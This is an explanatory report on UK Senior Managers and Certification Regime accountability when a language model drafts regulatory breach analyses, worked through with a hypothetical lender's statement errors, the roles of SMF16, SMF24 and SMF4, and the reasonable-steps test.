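# Senior manager accountability in UK financial services when AI assesses regulatory breaches

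## What the regime requires and what a breach analysis is

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime is a set of UK laws and regulatory rules that makes named individuals in financial firms personally accountable for defined parts of the business. It has applied to banks since 2016 and has since been extended to most other financial firms. When a firm breaks a rule, the firm is accountable for the breach, but a regulator can also ask which senior manager was responsible for that area and what they did to prevent it. Much of the answer depends on the breach analysis, a document that sets out what happened and whether it broke a rule. Compliance staff write it after something goes wrong, and software can now draft it in under a minute.

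### Origin, regulators and scope

The regime came out of the 2008 financial crisis. Senior bankers already needed a regulator's approval then, but few faced any personal penalty afterwards. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of MPs and peers, concluded that top bankers had escaped accountability by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded by writing individual accountability into statute in considerable detail. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) attributes that detail to low confidence in regulatory oversight after the crisis, and says the regime aims to reduce harm to consumers, strengthen market integrity and make firms sounder.

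Two regulators run the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and the largest investment firms. A bank or an insurer answers to both, while a mortgage broker or an asset manager usually answers to the FCA alone. Each regulator has its own list of senior roles and its own rulebook. According to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), the regime ensures that firms identify the right senior decision-makers and that these people know what they are accountable for. The PRA adds that the regime is widely thought to have made firms safer, though the PRA is not a neutral judge of its own rules.

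The regime first applied to banks, building societies, credit unions and the largest investment firms, in March 2016. It extended to insurers in December 2018 and to firms regulated only by the FCA a year later, with lighter requirements for the smaller and simpler ones. Appointed representatives, which sell financial products under another firm's authorisation, are among the businesses still outside it, and the government consulted until April 2026 on bringing them in.

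### The three parts

Senior managers are at the top of the regime. Each holds a Senior Management Function (SMF), a role such as chief executive, finance director or head of compliance, and normally needs a regulator's approval before starting. The firm first has to satisfy itself that the candidate is "fit and proper", meaning honest, competent and financially sound. A Statement of Responsibilities then records what the person is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can take action against a senior manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach. Lawyers call this the duty of responsibility.

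Certified staff rank below senior managers but have jobs that could do significant harm to the firm or its customers, such as trader or mortgage adviser. The firm must assess and certify them every year, and they do not need a regulator's approval. In large firms this means thousands of assessments, and several firms told the UK government that the certificate had become a formality. This is one reason ministers plan to remove this part of the regime from statute and leave it to the regulators' rulebooks.

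The conduct rules apply most widely, covering almost everyone in a firm except staff in purely supporting jobs such as catering or security. They require, among other things, integrity, due skill and care, openness with regulators and fair treatment of customers. Senior managers must follow four further rules. They must take reasonable steps to keep their area under effective control, and reasonable steps to see that it complies with the regulators' requirements. They must delegate only to an appropriate person and oversee how that person does the job. They must also disclose to the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to be told.

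All three parts apply to people. Software cannot hold a senior management function or a certificate, and it cannot breach a conduct rule. If a firm gives a model work that a compliance analyst used to do, the analyst's personal obligations stay with the people left in the process. A junior employee who approves a bad draft without checking it properly may have failed to show due skill and care, and the manager who set up the process may have failed to control it.

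### The head of compliance

The central function is SMF16, compliance oversight. It is on the FCA's list, so the FCA approves the person who holds it, including in banks and insurers. The holder is responsible for the firm's compliance function, whose staff advise the business on what the rules mean, monitor whether its procedures work, and report on both to the board. In most firms the same team also reports breaches to the FCA.

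Running compliance is a different job from running the business it monitors. The head of a lending division, not the SMF16 holder, decides how the firm produces customer statements, which system prints them and how many people look after it. FCA rules generally keep compliance staff out of the activities they monitor, because people who helped to design a process are poor judges of whether it failed. Small firms have some latitude, and one person there may hold several functions. The compliance function must also have the authority, resources, expertise and access to information it needs.

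A single incident can therefore involve the responsibilities of two senior managers. If a firm sends out statements with errors, the executive in charge of producing them answers for the faulty process. The SMF16 holder answers for whether compliance then identified the problem, assessed it properly and made sure the firm told the regulator if it had to. An AI tool that assesses breaches clearly affects the SMF16 holder's responsibility, even though the technology department probably bought it and operations may run it.

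### A breach analysis, before and after

A hypothetical lender has 40,000 personal-loan customers and should send each of them a yearly statement. A software change delays 6,200 statements by five weeks, and 310 of those show the wrong balance. The firm has to decide whether this broke a rule, how serious it was, whether to tell the regulator and what to put right. A breach analysis is the firm's written assessment of these questions.

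Deciding whether to notify the FCA takes careful judgement, because firms must report significant breaches but not every slip, and significance depends on facts that the first incident report rarely contains. Here, the firm needs to know whether any of the 310 customers paid too much because of the wrong balance, whether some were already in arrears, and whether the same fault affected last year's statements without anyone noticing.

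No rule specifies who does each part of this work, and practice varies with the size of the firm. The table compares a conventional arrangement in a mid-sized firm with one built around an AI model.

| Step | Conventional arrangement | Language model with a brief review |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | A compliance analyst pulls account records, opens a sample and questions the operations team | The model processes the incident log and whatever records the firm has connected to it |
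| Draft | The same analyst writes the assessment, often over several days | The model generates it in under a minute |
| Check | A senior colleague or a lawyer reads the draft and questions the analyst | One person reads the draft for a few minutes |
| Sign | The SMF16 holder or a deputy decides whether to notify the FCA | The same reader approves the draft; the SMF16 holder may see only a monthly summary |

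A language model is software that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next likely fragment, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Given an incident log and the text of a rule, it can produce a fluent assessment that will read equally well whether or not its facts are right.

Both arrangements end with a human signature, but they differ in what the signatory, or someone the signatory can question, has seen. An analyst who writes an assessment has had to open the accounts, whereas a person who approves one may have read only the assessment. Suppose the figure of 310 is wrong because the operations team counted errors in only one of the lender's two letter templates. An analyst who opens twenty accounts at random may find a wrong balance that is not on the list and start asking questions. A model that has only the log will repeat the 310, and its reviewer has nothing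 to compare the number with. If the real figure is 3,000 and the firm relies on the draft to decide that it need not notify, the result is a missed breach, meaning a reportable breach that the firm treated as not reportable.

The model should be compared with real analysts, who get tired and also copy numbers out of incident logs. A model with access to all 6,200 statements could check every one, which no analyst would do by hand, and it might well find the second template before an analyst did. Whether the error is caught therefore depends largely on which records the firm connects to the model, and on whether the human reviewer looks at those records at all in the few minutes spent reading the analysis.

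Published work already shows language models doing something close to the core of this task. Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil (2026), in *Supervisory screening with large language models*, built a procedure at the Bank for International Settlements that compares bond prospectuses with capital rules and ranks the places where the two seem to diverge. The prospectuses were for Additional Tier 1 bonds, which take losses when a bank gets into serious trouble. On anonymised documents from Credit Suisse and Yes Bank, the procedure found differences between rule and prospectus that later mattered in disputes over those losses. This is a respectable result on real documents, but two known cases are a small test. The procedure also gives a human supervisor a ranked list to investigate, whereas a finished draft breach analysis that says "not notifiable" and gets only a brief review tends to end the human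 work.

The Mills Review, which the FCA's board commissioned to look at AI in retail finance up to 2030 and beyond, describes such differences using an "autonomy spectrum" of five roles (Mills, 2026, *AI and the future of retail financial services*). As operator, a person uses AI as a tool. As collaborator, the person plans and acts together with it. At the consultant stage, the AI compares options and recommends one, and the person decides. As approver, the person authorises actions that the AI has prepared, and as observer, the person only monitors outcomes while the AI acts within agreed limits. A firm's policy document will probably place breach analysis at the consultant stage, because the model only recommends. But if the person spends three minutes on each draft and rarely changes one, "approver" describes the role more accurately.

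### How far UK firms have gone

The newest figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey of the sector by the Bank of England and the FCA, published on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part and 86% of them were using AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators warn against reading those three percentages as a clean trend, since the respondents and the scope of the survey changed. Generative AI, which includes language models, made up 56% of all reported systems.

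A smaller group of 105 firms completed the full survey, which included detailed questions on AI agents, systems that can carry out a task in several steps. Of these firms, 80% had deployed agents. Just 2% had agents with broad autonomy, whereas 80% reported agents that support a human decision and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. In UK finance, then, a person is still usually involved in the final decision. How much that person does is a separate question, and the firms' answers on governance are not very reassuring. Although 94% had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems.

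Compliance accounted for at most 11% of the AI systems that firms reported. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that operations and IT made up about 31% of systems and no other area more than 11%. This does not show how many firms use AI for compliance, because the ten heaviest users accounted for 43% of all systems and almost half of firms reported ten or fewer.

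Compliance teams also tend to buy these tools from outside. Tech Monitor reported that external suppliers provided 64% of AI use cases in risk and compliance in the 2024 survey, the second-highest share after human resources. This matters to an SMF16 holder because firms understand bought systems much less well than their own. In the 2026 figures Wraight gives, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for in-house systems, and 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts.

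None of these figures measures breach analysis separately. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that the leading risk and compliance uses worldwide are fraud detection, at 58% of industry respondents, and credit risk modelling, at 54%. No UK firm appears to have said publicly that it uses a model to assess its own breaches. The nearest named example is ClearBank, which supplies banking services to other companies. The UK government's *ClearBank* case study describes a tool that checks the bank's internal policies for misalignment, another that reviews client requests and handles complaints before they escalate, and a third that compares a prospective client's documents with the bank's criteria and summarises the result. The third tool does something close in form to a breach analysis, because it compares facts with a standard and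 writes up the findings, but it assesses a prospective client and not the bank's own failure.

The public silence may mean that few firms do this, or that few care to advertise it. Some evidence supports the second reading. FF News reported on research by Smarsh, which sells software for recording and supervising business communications. The research suggests that firms already use AI to write compliance documents and that people thoroughly review fewer than half of those documents. This finding deserves limited weight because Smarsh has an interest in it and it concerns compliance documents in general, but the same habit of brief review would cause trouble in a breach analysis.

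No firm argued to the Mills review that the accountability model for senior managers should change. The review also says the model still applies, but leaves firms and regulators to work out how it operates as AI systems become more autonomous. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the regime has no AI-specific guidance and that most of the enforcement record predates the use of AI, although it thinks the older material provides part of the answer. Firms must still find, assess and report their breaches. It is not yet settled what the SMF16 holder must do in person, and be able to prove afterwards, when an AI model has written the analysis and a colleague has spent three minutes reading it.

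## Naming the senior manager who answers for the model's work

When a regulator investigates a missed breach, it has to establish whose job the decision was. The duty of responsibility applies only to a senior manager who was responsible, at the time, for managing the activity in which the firm broke the rule. Buying a breach-analysis model does not change that condition, because the model is a tool people use within an activity that should already have a manager.

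### From the activity to a name

Suppose the lender with the late statements relied on a model's draft and wrongly decided that the incident was not notifiable. An investigator would begin by describing the activity narrowly enough to identify who was responsible for it. Because "use of AI" would involve much of the executive committee, the investigator would instead ask who decides whether a lending incident must be reported to the FCA, which leads to the compliance function.

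The next step is to read the Statements of Responsibilities, one for each senior manager. *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026), a PRA supervisory statement for banks and similar firms, describes what they should contain. One part lists Prescribed Responsibilities, which are duties on the regulators' lists that a firm must allocate to named senior managers. Another covers the business areas and functions for which the person has overall responsibility. A third covers additional responsibilities, typically projects with an end date, such as a major overhaul of IT systems. Some responsibility comes with the title alone. A head of internal audit, for example, answers for managing internal audit even if the firm has allocated that person nothing else. SMF16 works in much the same way for compliance.

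The investigator then compares the statements with the firm's management responsibilities map, a single document that sets out who is responsible for what, who reports to whom and why any responsibility is shared. If the map assigns breach assessment to compliance while the chief operating officer's statement includes "AI-assisted regulatory processes", the responsibilities overlap, and the firm should have noticed this earlier. Banks, insurers and the larger FCA-only firms must keep a map. In smaller firms, which don't have to keep one, the individual statements must be clear on their own.

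These documents are evidence of who is responsible, but they are not conclusive. The PRA treats responsibility as a question of fact and may look beyond both the statements and the map. If emails show that the chief operating officer personally chose the threshold below which the model labels an incident minor, that officer may be responsible for part of the judgement, even if the map assigns that judgement to compliance. More than one senior manager may be responsible, and the PRA may then consider action against one, some or all of them.

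### Four responsibilities around one model

In a large firm, a breach-analysis model affects the work of at least four senior managers. The table shows how responsibility for the lender's incident would usually be divided among them.

| Responsibility | Usual holder | Part in the lender's incident | Where the role exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business area | Head of lending | The faulty statements, and the facts in the incident log | Every firm has someone, often a director in small ones |
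| Judgement on the breach | SMF16, compliance oversight | Whether the incident broke a rule and whether to notify the FCA | Most firms, though some of the smallest do not need one |
| Technology | SMF24, chief operations | The system, its security and its connections to loan records | Banks, insurers and "enhanced" FCA-only firms |
| Model risk | SMF4, chief risk | How risky the firm considers the model, and who tests it independently | Banks, insurers and enhanced firms, where their size justifies it |

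Enhanced firms are the largest or most complex firms that the FCA alone regulates. Most of the others are "core" firms, and the simplest are "limited scope". The law firm Hogan Lovells says that neither core nor limited scope firms have to appoint an SMF4 or SMF24. The PRA also does not expect a bank with assets of £250 million or less to have many senior managers beyond its chief executive, finance chief and chair, and a credit union needs only one senior manager.

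The head of lending's title varies too. SMF6 is for the head of a "key business area", which must have at least £10 billion in assets and bring in more than a fifth of revenue. In a smaller bank the same person might be an executive director (SMF3) or hold SMF18, which covers people who run an area but have no other senior function. Whatever the title, the head of lending supplies the facts, so if the figure of 310 is too low, the error was already in the incident log before compliance or the model was involved.

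The SMF16 holder remains responsible for the judgement on the breach because the model is drafting work that the compliance function exists to produce. That person would answer for how compliance supervised a poorly trained analyst, and there seems to be little reason for the responsibility to move elsewhere when software replaces the analyst.

The chief operations function is a strong candidate to answer for the technology. The PRA defines the function as "responsibility for the internal operations and technology of a firm", and technology here includes services that support decisions. A model that recommends "not notifiable" is fairly clearly such a service. The chief risk officer is concerned with model risk, the danger that a firm acts on a flawed model or misuses a sound one. In its 2023 model-risk statement, the PRA expects the banks within scope to name a senior manager for the whole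 framework. But a risk team used to models that produce numbers may never list a tool that produces prose as a model, and then nobody independent tests it.

Addleshaw Goddard thinks it unlikely that a senior manager could escape responsibility by pointing to the colleagues who run IT and risk. A reliable system and a completed risk review therefore help the SMF16 holder, but neither replaces compliance's own control over how its staff use the drafts.

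### Why there is no senior manager for AI

None of these four roles is an AI role, although regulators have considered one for years. *AI governance for financial services firms* (2021), a briefing on an AI forum run by the FCA and the Bank of England, suggested that the choice between a single chief AI officer and shared responsibility would depend on how mature a firm's AI was and what skills its senior managers had.

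In October 2022, the Bank of England published *DP5/22* (2022), a discussion paper written jointly with the FCA. Hogan Lovells reported that it asked for views on a dedicated senior management function for AI, a new Prescribed Responsibility for AI, or both. A dedicated function would create a new post whose holder needs approval, while a Prescribed Responsibility would add a duty to an existing post. DLA Piper's *Financial Services in Focus* describes the proposed duty as oversight of AI development, testing, deployment, monitoring and control. The regulators conceded that firms' use of AI might not yet be material enough to justify the change.

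Most respondents opposed the new duty. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), the feedback statement on the paper, summarises 54 responses without naming the respondents. Several argued that a firm uses AI in too many ways for one person to answer for them all, or that existing responsibilities already covered those uses. Many wanted the managers of each business area to remain accountable for the AI used there. Some objected that a special duty for AI would not be technology-neutral, and two feared that it would overburden the SMF24 holder, who would most likely receive it. Supporters expected a named person to have a real incentive to oversee AI properly, and two thought regulators would benefit from a single point of contact. Industry bodies and banks sent more than two-fifths of the responses, and their members and managers would have carried the new duty, so the majority's opposition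 is not strong evidence against the duty by itself.

The regulators have held the same position since. In April 2024, two deputy governors of the Bank of England wrote to ministers about the Bank's work on AI (Woods and Breeden, 2024), and DLA Piper read the letter as showing that the PRA was not contemplating a specific AI responsibility. According to Addleshaw Goddard, both regulators told the House of Commons Treasury Committee, in evidence for its January 2026 report, that no dedicated function was needed. The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers, but did not ask for a dedicated function.

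On 19 October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). Governance and accountability is one of the three main subjects, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. A month after publishing the examples, the FCA reminded firms that use AI agents that the business and its senior managers remain responsible for the firm's obligations, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported. Firms therefore can't blame the software, but the reminder doesn't explain how to divide the work among four executives.

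The case for a dedicated function is stronger than it was in 2022, when there was doubt about materiality, because most firms in the regulators' latest survey now use AI. HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports complaints that it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they do not fully understand. It also reports that the FCA considers such understanding a reasonable expectation. A specialist could at least keep a full list of the firm's models and explain their weaknesses to everyone else.

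But wider use of AI has also strengthened the main objection, because the more parts of a firm use models, the less one person can know about what each is doing. For breach analysis, an AI chief would have no special competence to decide whether 310 wrong balances are significant, and the SMF16 holder would still have to decide. Naming a fifth manager might also lead the other four to relax. The objection is weaker for technical oversight, and a firm that wants an AI lead does not need to wait for the regulators, because the PRA lets firms assign additional responsibilities to a senior manager, provided these do not modify or qualify the prescribed ones. Several respondents in 2023 also noted the value of a central AI function or committee, and the Bank of England said that firms could combine one with accountability in each business area.

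### The same incident in three firms

In a bank with all four roles, whether anyone besides the head of lending and the SMF16 holder is involved depends on why the model missed the second letter template. If compliance asked for access to all loan records and the technology team connected only the incident log, the SMF24 holder has to explain the omission. If the risk function classed the model as a low-risk writing aid and exempted it from testing, the SMF4 holder has to explain that decision. The bank's chair or the chair of its audit committee, whichever of them is responsible for ensuring the integrity and independence of the compliance function, may also face questions, for example if the lending division had been able to edit the model's instructions.

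A task can be missed at this bank because each executive assumes another has covered it. The compliance executive believes that the technology team has connected the right records, while the technology executive believes that the compliance team has specified which records those are. Both beliefs are reasonable, and the gap can last for years if nothing goes visibly wrong.

At a twelve-person lender regulated only by the FCA, one director runs lending, holds SMF16, chose the model and approves its drafts. The firm has no SMF24 or SMF4 and does not need them. Hogan Lovells saw a potential gap, since such firms might fall short of future expectations on AI oversight. The FCA addressed this in its April 2024 update. According to DLA Piper's summary, every senior manager's obligation to take reasonable steps to control their business covers the safe use of AI, including in core and limited scope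 firms. The director is therefore accountable for everything, but there is still no second opinion, because the person judging the incident also runs the business that caused it. A sensible small firm might ask another director or an outside compliance consultant to read the "not notifiable" drafts. More firms may fall into this category because the FCA raised some of the thresholds for enhanced status by 30% in July 2026.

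The third firm is a mid-sized bank that buys its model from a vendor. A vendor cannot hold a senior management function, and its engineers normally fall outside the conduct rules. Addleshaw Goddard says the regime leaves the role of software engineers outside the regulated business unclear. The bank's own position is clearer, as the PRA says it might, for example, pursue executives if a firm's management fails to monitor an outsourced service. Compliance with the outsourcing rules is a Prescribed Responsibility, and the SMF24 holder is often responsible for vendor management.

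A software subscription may not count as outsourcing, so if the bank licenses a tool that its own staff operate, the executive responsible for outsourcing may never see the contract. The vendor can then replace the underlying model without anyone in compliance knowing that the drafts come from a different system. A senior manager's statement of responsibilities should cover vendor changes, whether or not the contract is legally classed as outsourcing.

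If a parent company abroad supplies the model to its UK bank as a group service, the UK SMF16 holder still answers for UK breach decisions. But if a group executive sets the model's criteria for notifiability and the UK team cannot change them, that executive may need approval as a Group Entity Senior Manager (SMF7). The PRA's test is whether someone in the group exercises significant influence over the UK firm, is directly responsible for decisions on its regulated activities, and has not delegated those decisions to a senior manager at the UK firm. An executive who only sets a worldwide AI strategy would probably not meet this test. The SMF24 holder can also be based in a group company, so the person in charge of the technology may work in a different country from the person who relies on it.

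### Writing the division down

Most of these gaps concern a few decisions that belong partly to compliance and partly to technology. Before the tool goes into use, a firm should name who writes the instructions that define "significant" for the model, who chooses the records it can search, who is told when the model changes, and who can switch it off.

The PRA suggests about 300 words of free text for each responsibility in a Statement of Responsibilities. It warns that much shorter text will often lack the necessary detail, except in smaller and simpler firms. The text should describe what the person is responsible for, not how they carry it out. The following extracts are illustrative rather than regulatory wording, and a real statement would need more detail about the firm.

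> In this illustrative entry, the SMF16 holder is responsible for the firm's assessment of suspected regulatory breaches and for decisions on whether to notify the FCA, including where a language model produces the first draft. This includes responsibility for the instructions given to the model, the records an assessment must rely on, the standard of human review, and the decision to suspend the model's use.

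> **SMF24 (illustrative):** The holder is responsible for operating and securing the breach-analysis system and for its connections to the records that the SMF16 holder specifies. This includes managing the supplier and informing the SMF16 and SMF4 holders before any change to the underlying model takes effect.

> **SMF4 (illustrative):** The holder is responsible for the firm's model-risk framework, including the risk rating of the breach-analysis system and its independent testing before use and after material changes.

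The SMF16 extract makes compliance responsible for choosing the records, and the SMF24 extract makes technology responsible for connecting them. If the second letter template is missing, an investigator can find out fairly quickly whether compliance failed to ask for it or technology failed to deliver it. None of the extracts has a sentence beginning "This does not include", because the PRA does not want free text to dilute a responsibility, and if four executives disclaimed the same task, nobody would be responsible for it.

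Two people who share a senior management function are each accountable for all of it. The exception is the chief operations function, which a firm may split among up to three people if their statements of responsibilities make the boundaries clear. A bank with separate heads of operations and technology should therefore state which of them is responsible for the breach-analysis system.

### The junior reviewer

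The person who spends three minutes on the draft is usually a compliance analyst with no senior management function. The analyst is not subject to the duty of responsibility and does not need a Statement of Responsibilities, but must follow the individual conduct rules. The FCA can fine or ban someone for breaking those rules, and the firm must report certain disciplinary action it takes over a breach.

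A wrong approval is not automatically misconduct. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the FCA's guidance emphasises personal culpability, which depends on whether the conduct was deliberate and whether it fell below a reasonable standard in the circumstances. An analyst who receives forty drafts a day, cannot open the loan records and has instructions to check only that each section is complete can answer most criticism well. The defence is much weaker for an analyst who could open the records, had already seen complaints about balances missing from the list of 310, and approved the draft anyway.

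The first analyst's defence describes the process, and a senior manager is responsible for that process. A policy that names the reviewer as "accountable owner" of each assessment therefore gives the SMF16 holder little protection. The analyst still answers for the care they took with each draft, but the SMF16 holder answers for how much care the process allowed. If the analyst tells the SMF16 holder in writing that three minutes is too little time to check anything, the holder can no longer claim not to have known.

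## Applying the reasonable steps test to work done by a model

To establish misconduct, a regulator has to trace the lender's decision to the SMF16 holder and show that this person fell short of what the job required. The test is in section 66A of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the main statute on UK financial regulation, and section 66B repeats it almost word for word for the PRA. Neither section mentions software, so the same test applies whether a manager relied on a model or on a trainee.

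### What the regulator has to show

Section 66A gives the FCA three grounds for finding misconduct: a person broke a conduct rule, was knowingly concerned in a breach by the firm, or failed in the duty of responsibility. The FCA can use them together. Under the duty of responsibility, the FCA has to show that:

1. the firm broke a relevant requirement, usually one in the Act or in rules made under it;
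2. the manager was responsible at the time for managing the activity in which the firm broke it; and
3. the manager did not take the steps one could reasonably expect of a person in that position to avoid the breach or stop it continuing.

The SMF16 holder is accountable for the failure to notify, not for the wrong balances. That failure may breach Principle 11, which requires firms to be open with the FCA, and the detailed notification rules in SUP 15 of the FCA Handbook. The SUP 15 rules apply once a firm knows of a significant breach or has information that reasonably suggests one. If its complaints files contained letters from customers outside the list of 310, the lender probably had such information, even though nobody had connected the files to the model.

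If the incident was not in fact significant, the lender did not have to report it. The FCA would then have no case under the duty of responsibility, even if the draft was careless and reached the right answer by luck. It might still have a case under the conduct rules.

The PRA says the duty applies even if the firm's breach is not serious. But a regulator must also be satisfied that action is appropriate in all the circumstances, and seriousness can count in that decision. An SMF16 holder at a bank could face action from either regulator, because section 66B appears to cover every approved senior manager at a PRA firm, including those whom only the FCA approved.

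Firms often settle with the FCA and accept that they broke a rule, but the SMF16 holder can still dispute the breach. Under *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*, in the FCA's penalties manual, a finding by the FCA's decisions committee, a court or a tribunal does not bind a manager who took no part in the proceedings. The holder could therefore argue that even 3,000 wrong balances were not significant, whatever the lender had conceded.

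### Who bears the burden of proof

The regulator bears the burden of proof on every element. In a 2018 policy statement, the FCA wrote that the senior manager "does not need to show that they took reasonable steps". The FCA has to prove that they did not. The PRA's statement also puts the burden on the PRA.

Some of the confusion on this point comes from an earlier version of the law. Under the statute that Parliament passed in 2013, once a regulator had shown a breach in a manager's area, the manager would have had to show that they had acted reasonably. The law firm Baker McKenzie calls this a "presumption of responsibility". Many people protested that this was unfair, and Parliament amended the section in 2016. The amendment, which the legal database Better Regulation reproduces, removed subsection (6), which had contained the manager's defence, and added the failure to take reasonable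 steps to what the FCA must prove. The FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017) dates the duty from 10 May 2016, two months after the regime began for banks, so the reversed burden of proof appears never to have applied to anyone.

Some practitioner material still puts the burden of proof on the individual. Huntswood's *Embedding the senior managers and certification regime*, a consultancy's guide, tells firms that the FCA will hold individuals to account "if they cannot demonstrate" that they are taking reasonable steps. This misstates the law, but it is reasonable advice about what records to keep. The PRA may look for minutes, emails and telephone recordings, and if none of them shows the SMF16 holder asking how often the model was wrong, a regulator can suggest that the holder never asked.

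### The regulators' factors, applied to a breach analysis

The FCA compares the manager with "a competent SMF manager" at that time, in that individual's position, with the same role and responsibilities, and in all the circumstances. The PRA does not intend to judge with hindsight, which is important for a technology that changes every few months. A manager cannot be faulted for a decision made in June because of a weakness that researchers first report in December, but can be faulted for hearing of it in December and still doing nothing by March.

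The FCA then lists 18 considerations, and the PRA has shorter lists of its own. The FCA said in 2017 that both regulators expect the same steps under the duty. Neither regulator mentions AI in these lists. The table groups the considerations and applies them to the lender.

| What the regulators consider | Applied to the lender's model |
|---|---|
| The manager's role, and the firm's size and complexity | A large bank needs formal controls over the model. A twelve-person lender may manage with a checklist and a second reader. |
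| Care with the available information, and whether the conclusion was reasonable | Did the SMF16 holder notice that drafts relied on the incident log alone, and was there good reason to think the log complete? |
| Knowledge of regulatory concerns, and the response to suspected problems | What did the holder do after a reviewer or the FCA questioned the drafts, and how soon? |
| Other legal duties, and the firm's own procedures | If the firm's policy requires a lawyer to read certain decisions, did compliance keep that step after the model arrived? |
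| Delegation, reporting lines and checks on staff competence | Could the reviewer judge a draft, and did they know whom to tell about a doubtful one? |
| Assessment and monitoring of controls | Did the holder corroborate and challenge reports that the model was working well? |
| Understanding of the activity | Did the holder get an adequate explanation of the model's limits, or an independent opinion where nobody in the team could give one? |
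| Collective decisions | If a committee approved the model, did the holder read the test results before the meeting? |
| Time in the role, and handovers | Did the previous holder's notes mention known errors, and has the new holder had time to act on them? |
| Systems, controls and resources | Did compliance have enough people to review the drafts properly? |
| Alternatives and priorities at the time | Could the holder have connected the loan records, or limited the model to minor incidents, and how quickly? |

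One item on the FCA's list, about expanding the business without assessing the risks, could easily catch a compliance team by surprise. A firm might test and approve a model for incidents involving late letters. Six months later, staff might be using it for suspected mis-selling because it is quick and nobody told them not to. No one decided to expand its use, so no one assessed the risk. A competent SMF16 holder would probably have limited the types of incident the model could be used for and checked that staff kept to the limit.

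Even when the FCA can prove misconduct, it has to decide whether to act. It considers how quickly the person reported the breach, whether they cooperated, what they did to put it right, and whether the breach reveals systemic weaknesses. A model may make the manager's position worse on the last point, because a faulty definition of "significant" in its instructions can affect every draft, whereas an analyst who misunderstands the term gets some cases wrong. The FCA does not act against behaviour it considers in line with its own guidance at the time, which partly explains why firms are so keen for it to issue guidance on AI.

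### What the conduct rules add

In a conduct-rule case, the FCA has to prove that the individual broke a rule, but not that the firm did. COCON is the FCA's code of conduct for people who work in financial firms, and *COCON 2.2 Senior manager conduct rules* contains the four extra rules for senior managers, known as SC1 to SC4.

SC1 is the rule on effective control. The FCA's *COCON 4.2 Specific guidance on senior manager conduct rules* includes confusing reporting lines and uncertain levels of authorisation among its examples of a breach. A compliance team would be at risk here if nobody knew whether a junior reviewer was allowed to overrule the model.

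SC2, on compliance with regulatory requirements, is probably the most relevant rule for a missed breach. The FCA's examples of SC2 breaches, revised in April 2026, include failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm notifies the FCA when it should, and failing to ensure that the compliance function has access to all relevant information. A senior manager must also take reasonable steps to ensure that employees, officers, contractors and agents (people and companies acting for the firm, not AI agents) pass on any reportable matter they learn of. If a model flags a possible breach in a queue that nobody opens, nobody has learned of it, so the SMF16 holder has to make sure that somebody reads the queue.

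One factor in applying SC4, the rule on disclosure to the regulators, is whether a decision not to report followed "reasonable enquiry and analysis of the situation". Three minutes with a draft based on one log seems a rather thin enquiry for an incident that delayed 6,200 statements and put wrong balances on some of them. However, the FCA's guidance on SC4 concerns information the manager is aware of, and an SMF16 holder who sees only a monthly summary may never have heard of the incident. The FCA would then more naturally rely on SC1 or SC2 and ask why such a decision did not reach the manager.

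Individual conduct rule 2, on due skill, care and diligence, applies to the junior reviewer as well as the SMF16 holder. The FCA's *COCON 4 Specific guidance on conduct rules* includes extra guidance for managers and, since September 2026, has made clear that "manager" is not limited to line managers. The extra guidance could therefore cover a team leader who runs the queue of drafts but has no staff. Under this guidance, managers should test implausible explanations and maintain their understanding of work they have delegated.

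### Delegating to something that is not a person

SC3 is harder to apply to a model. It requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that they delegate only to "an appropriate person" and oversee the delegation effectively. In UK legislation, "person" can include a company but not software. The FCA expects the senior manager to have good reason to think that the delegate has the ability and time to do the task. FCA and PRA guidance also mentions the delegate's seniority. A language model may have something like competence, but it has no seniority and nobody can discipline it.

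It is more natural to treat a model as a tool the manager uses than as a delegate. If this wording meant that a manager who gives breach analysis to a model always breaks SC3, the same would be true of a manager who uses the software banks have long relied on to screen payments and flag suspicious trades. If the model is a tool, SC3 governs the SMF16 holder's decision to let a reviewer close incidents. SC1 and SC2 cover the model as part of the firm's systems of control, and individual rule 2 covers the holder's own care in relying on it.

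On this reading, SC3 is still quite demanding. The FCA gives the example of a compliance department with only enough resources for day-to-day issues, and says it would be unreasonable to delegate a complex problem to it without making sure it had the capacity. An analyst with forty drafts a day is in much the same position, however good the model is.

The outcome would usually be the same whichever rule applies. Suppose an analyst copied the wrong figure of 310 at one firm and a model did so at another. In both cases the FCA would ask whether the SMF16 holder had good grounds for trusting the analyst or model, watched the results and reacted to warning signs. The evidence would include qualifications and appraisals for the analyst, and test results and a history of changes for the model.

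Where the outcome differs, it is likely to be worse for the manager who used the model. The FCA does not discipline people under the conduct rules for the acts of others if they delegated and supervised appropriately. A manager who relied on an experienced analyst can point to a colleague with a personal duty of care, whereas one who relied on a model can point only to the reviewer and may have decided to limit what the reviewer saw.

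An analyst is also easier to question than a model, because the analyst can say which accounts they opened. A model asked the same question generates an answer that may not match what the system processed. The holder would need the system's logs or the loan records to check that answer.

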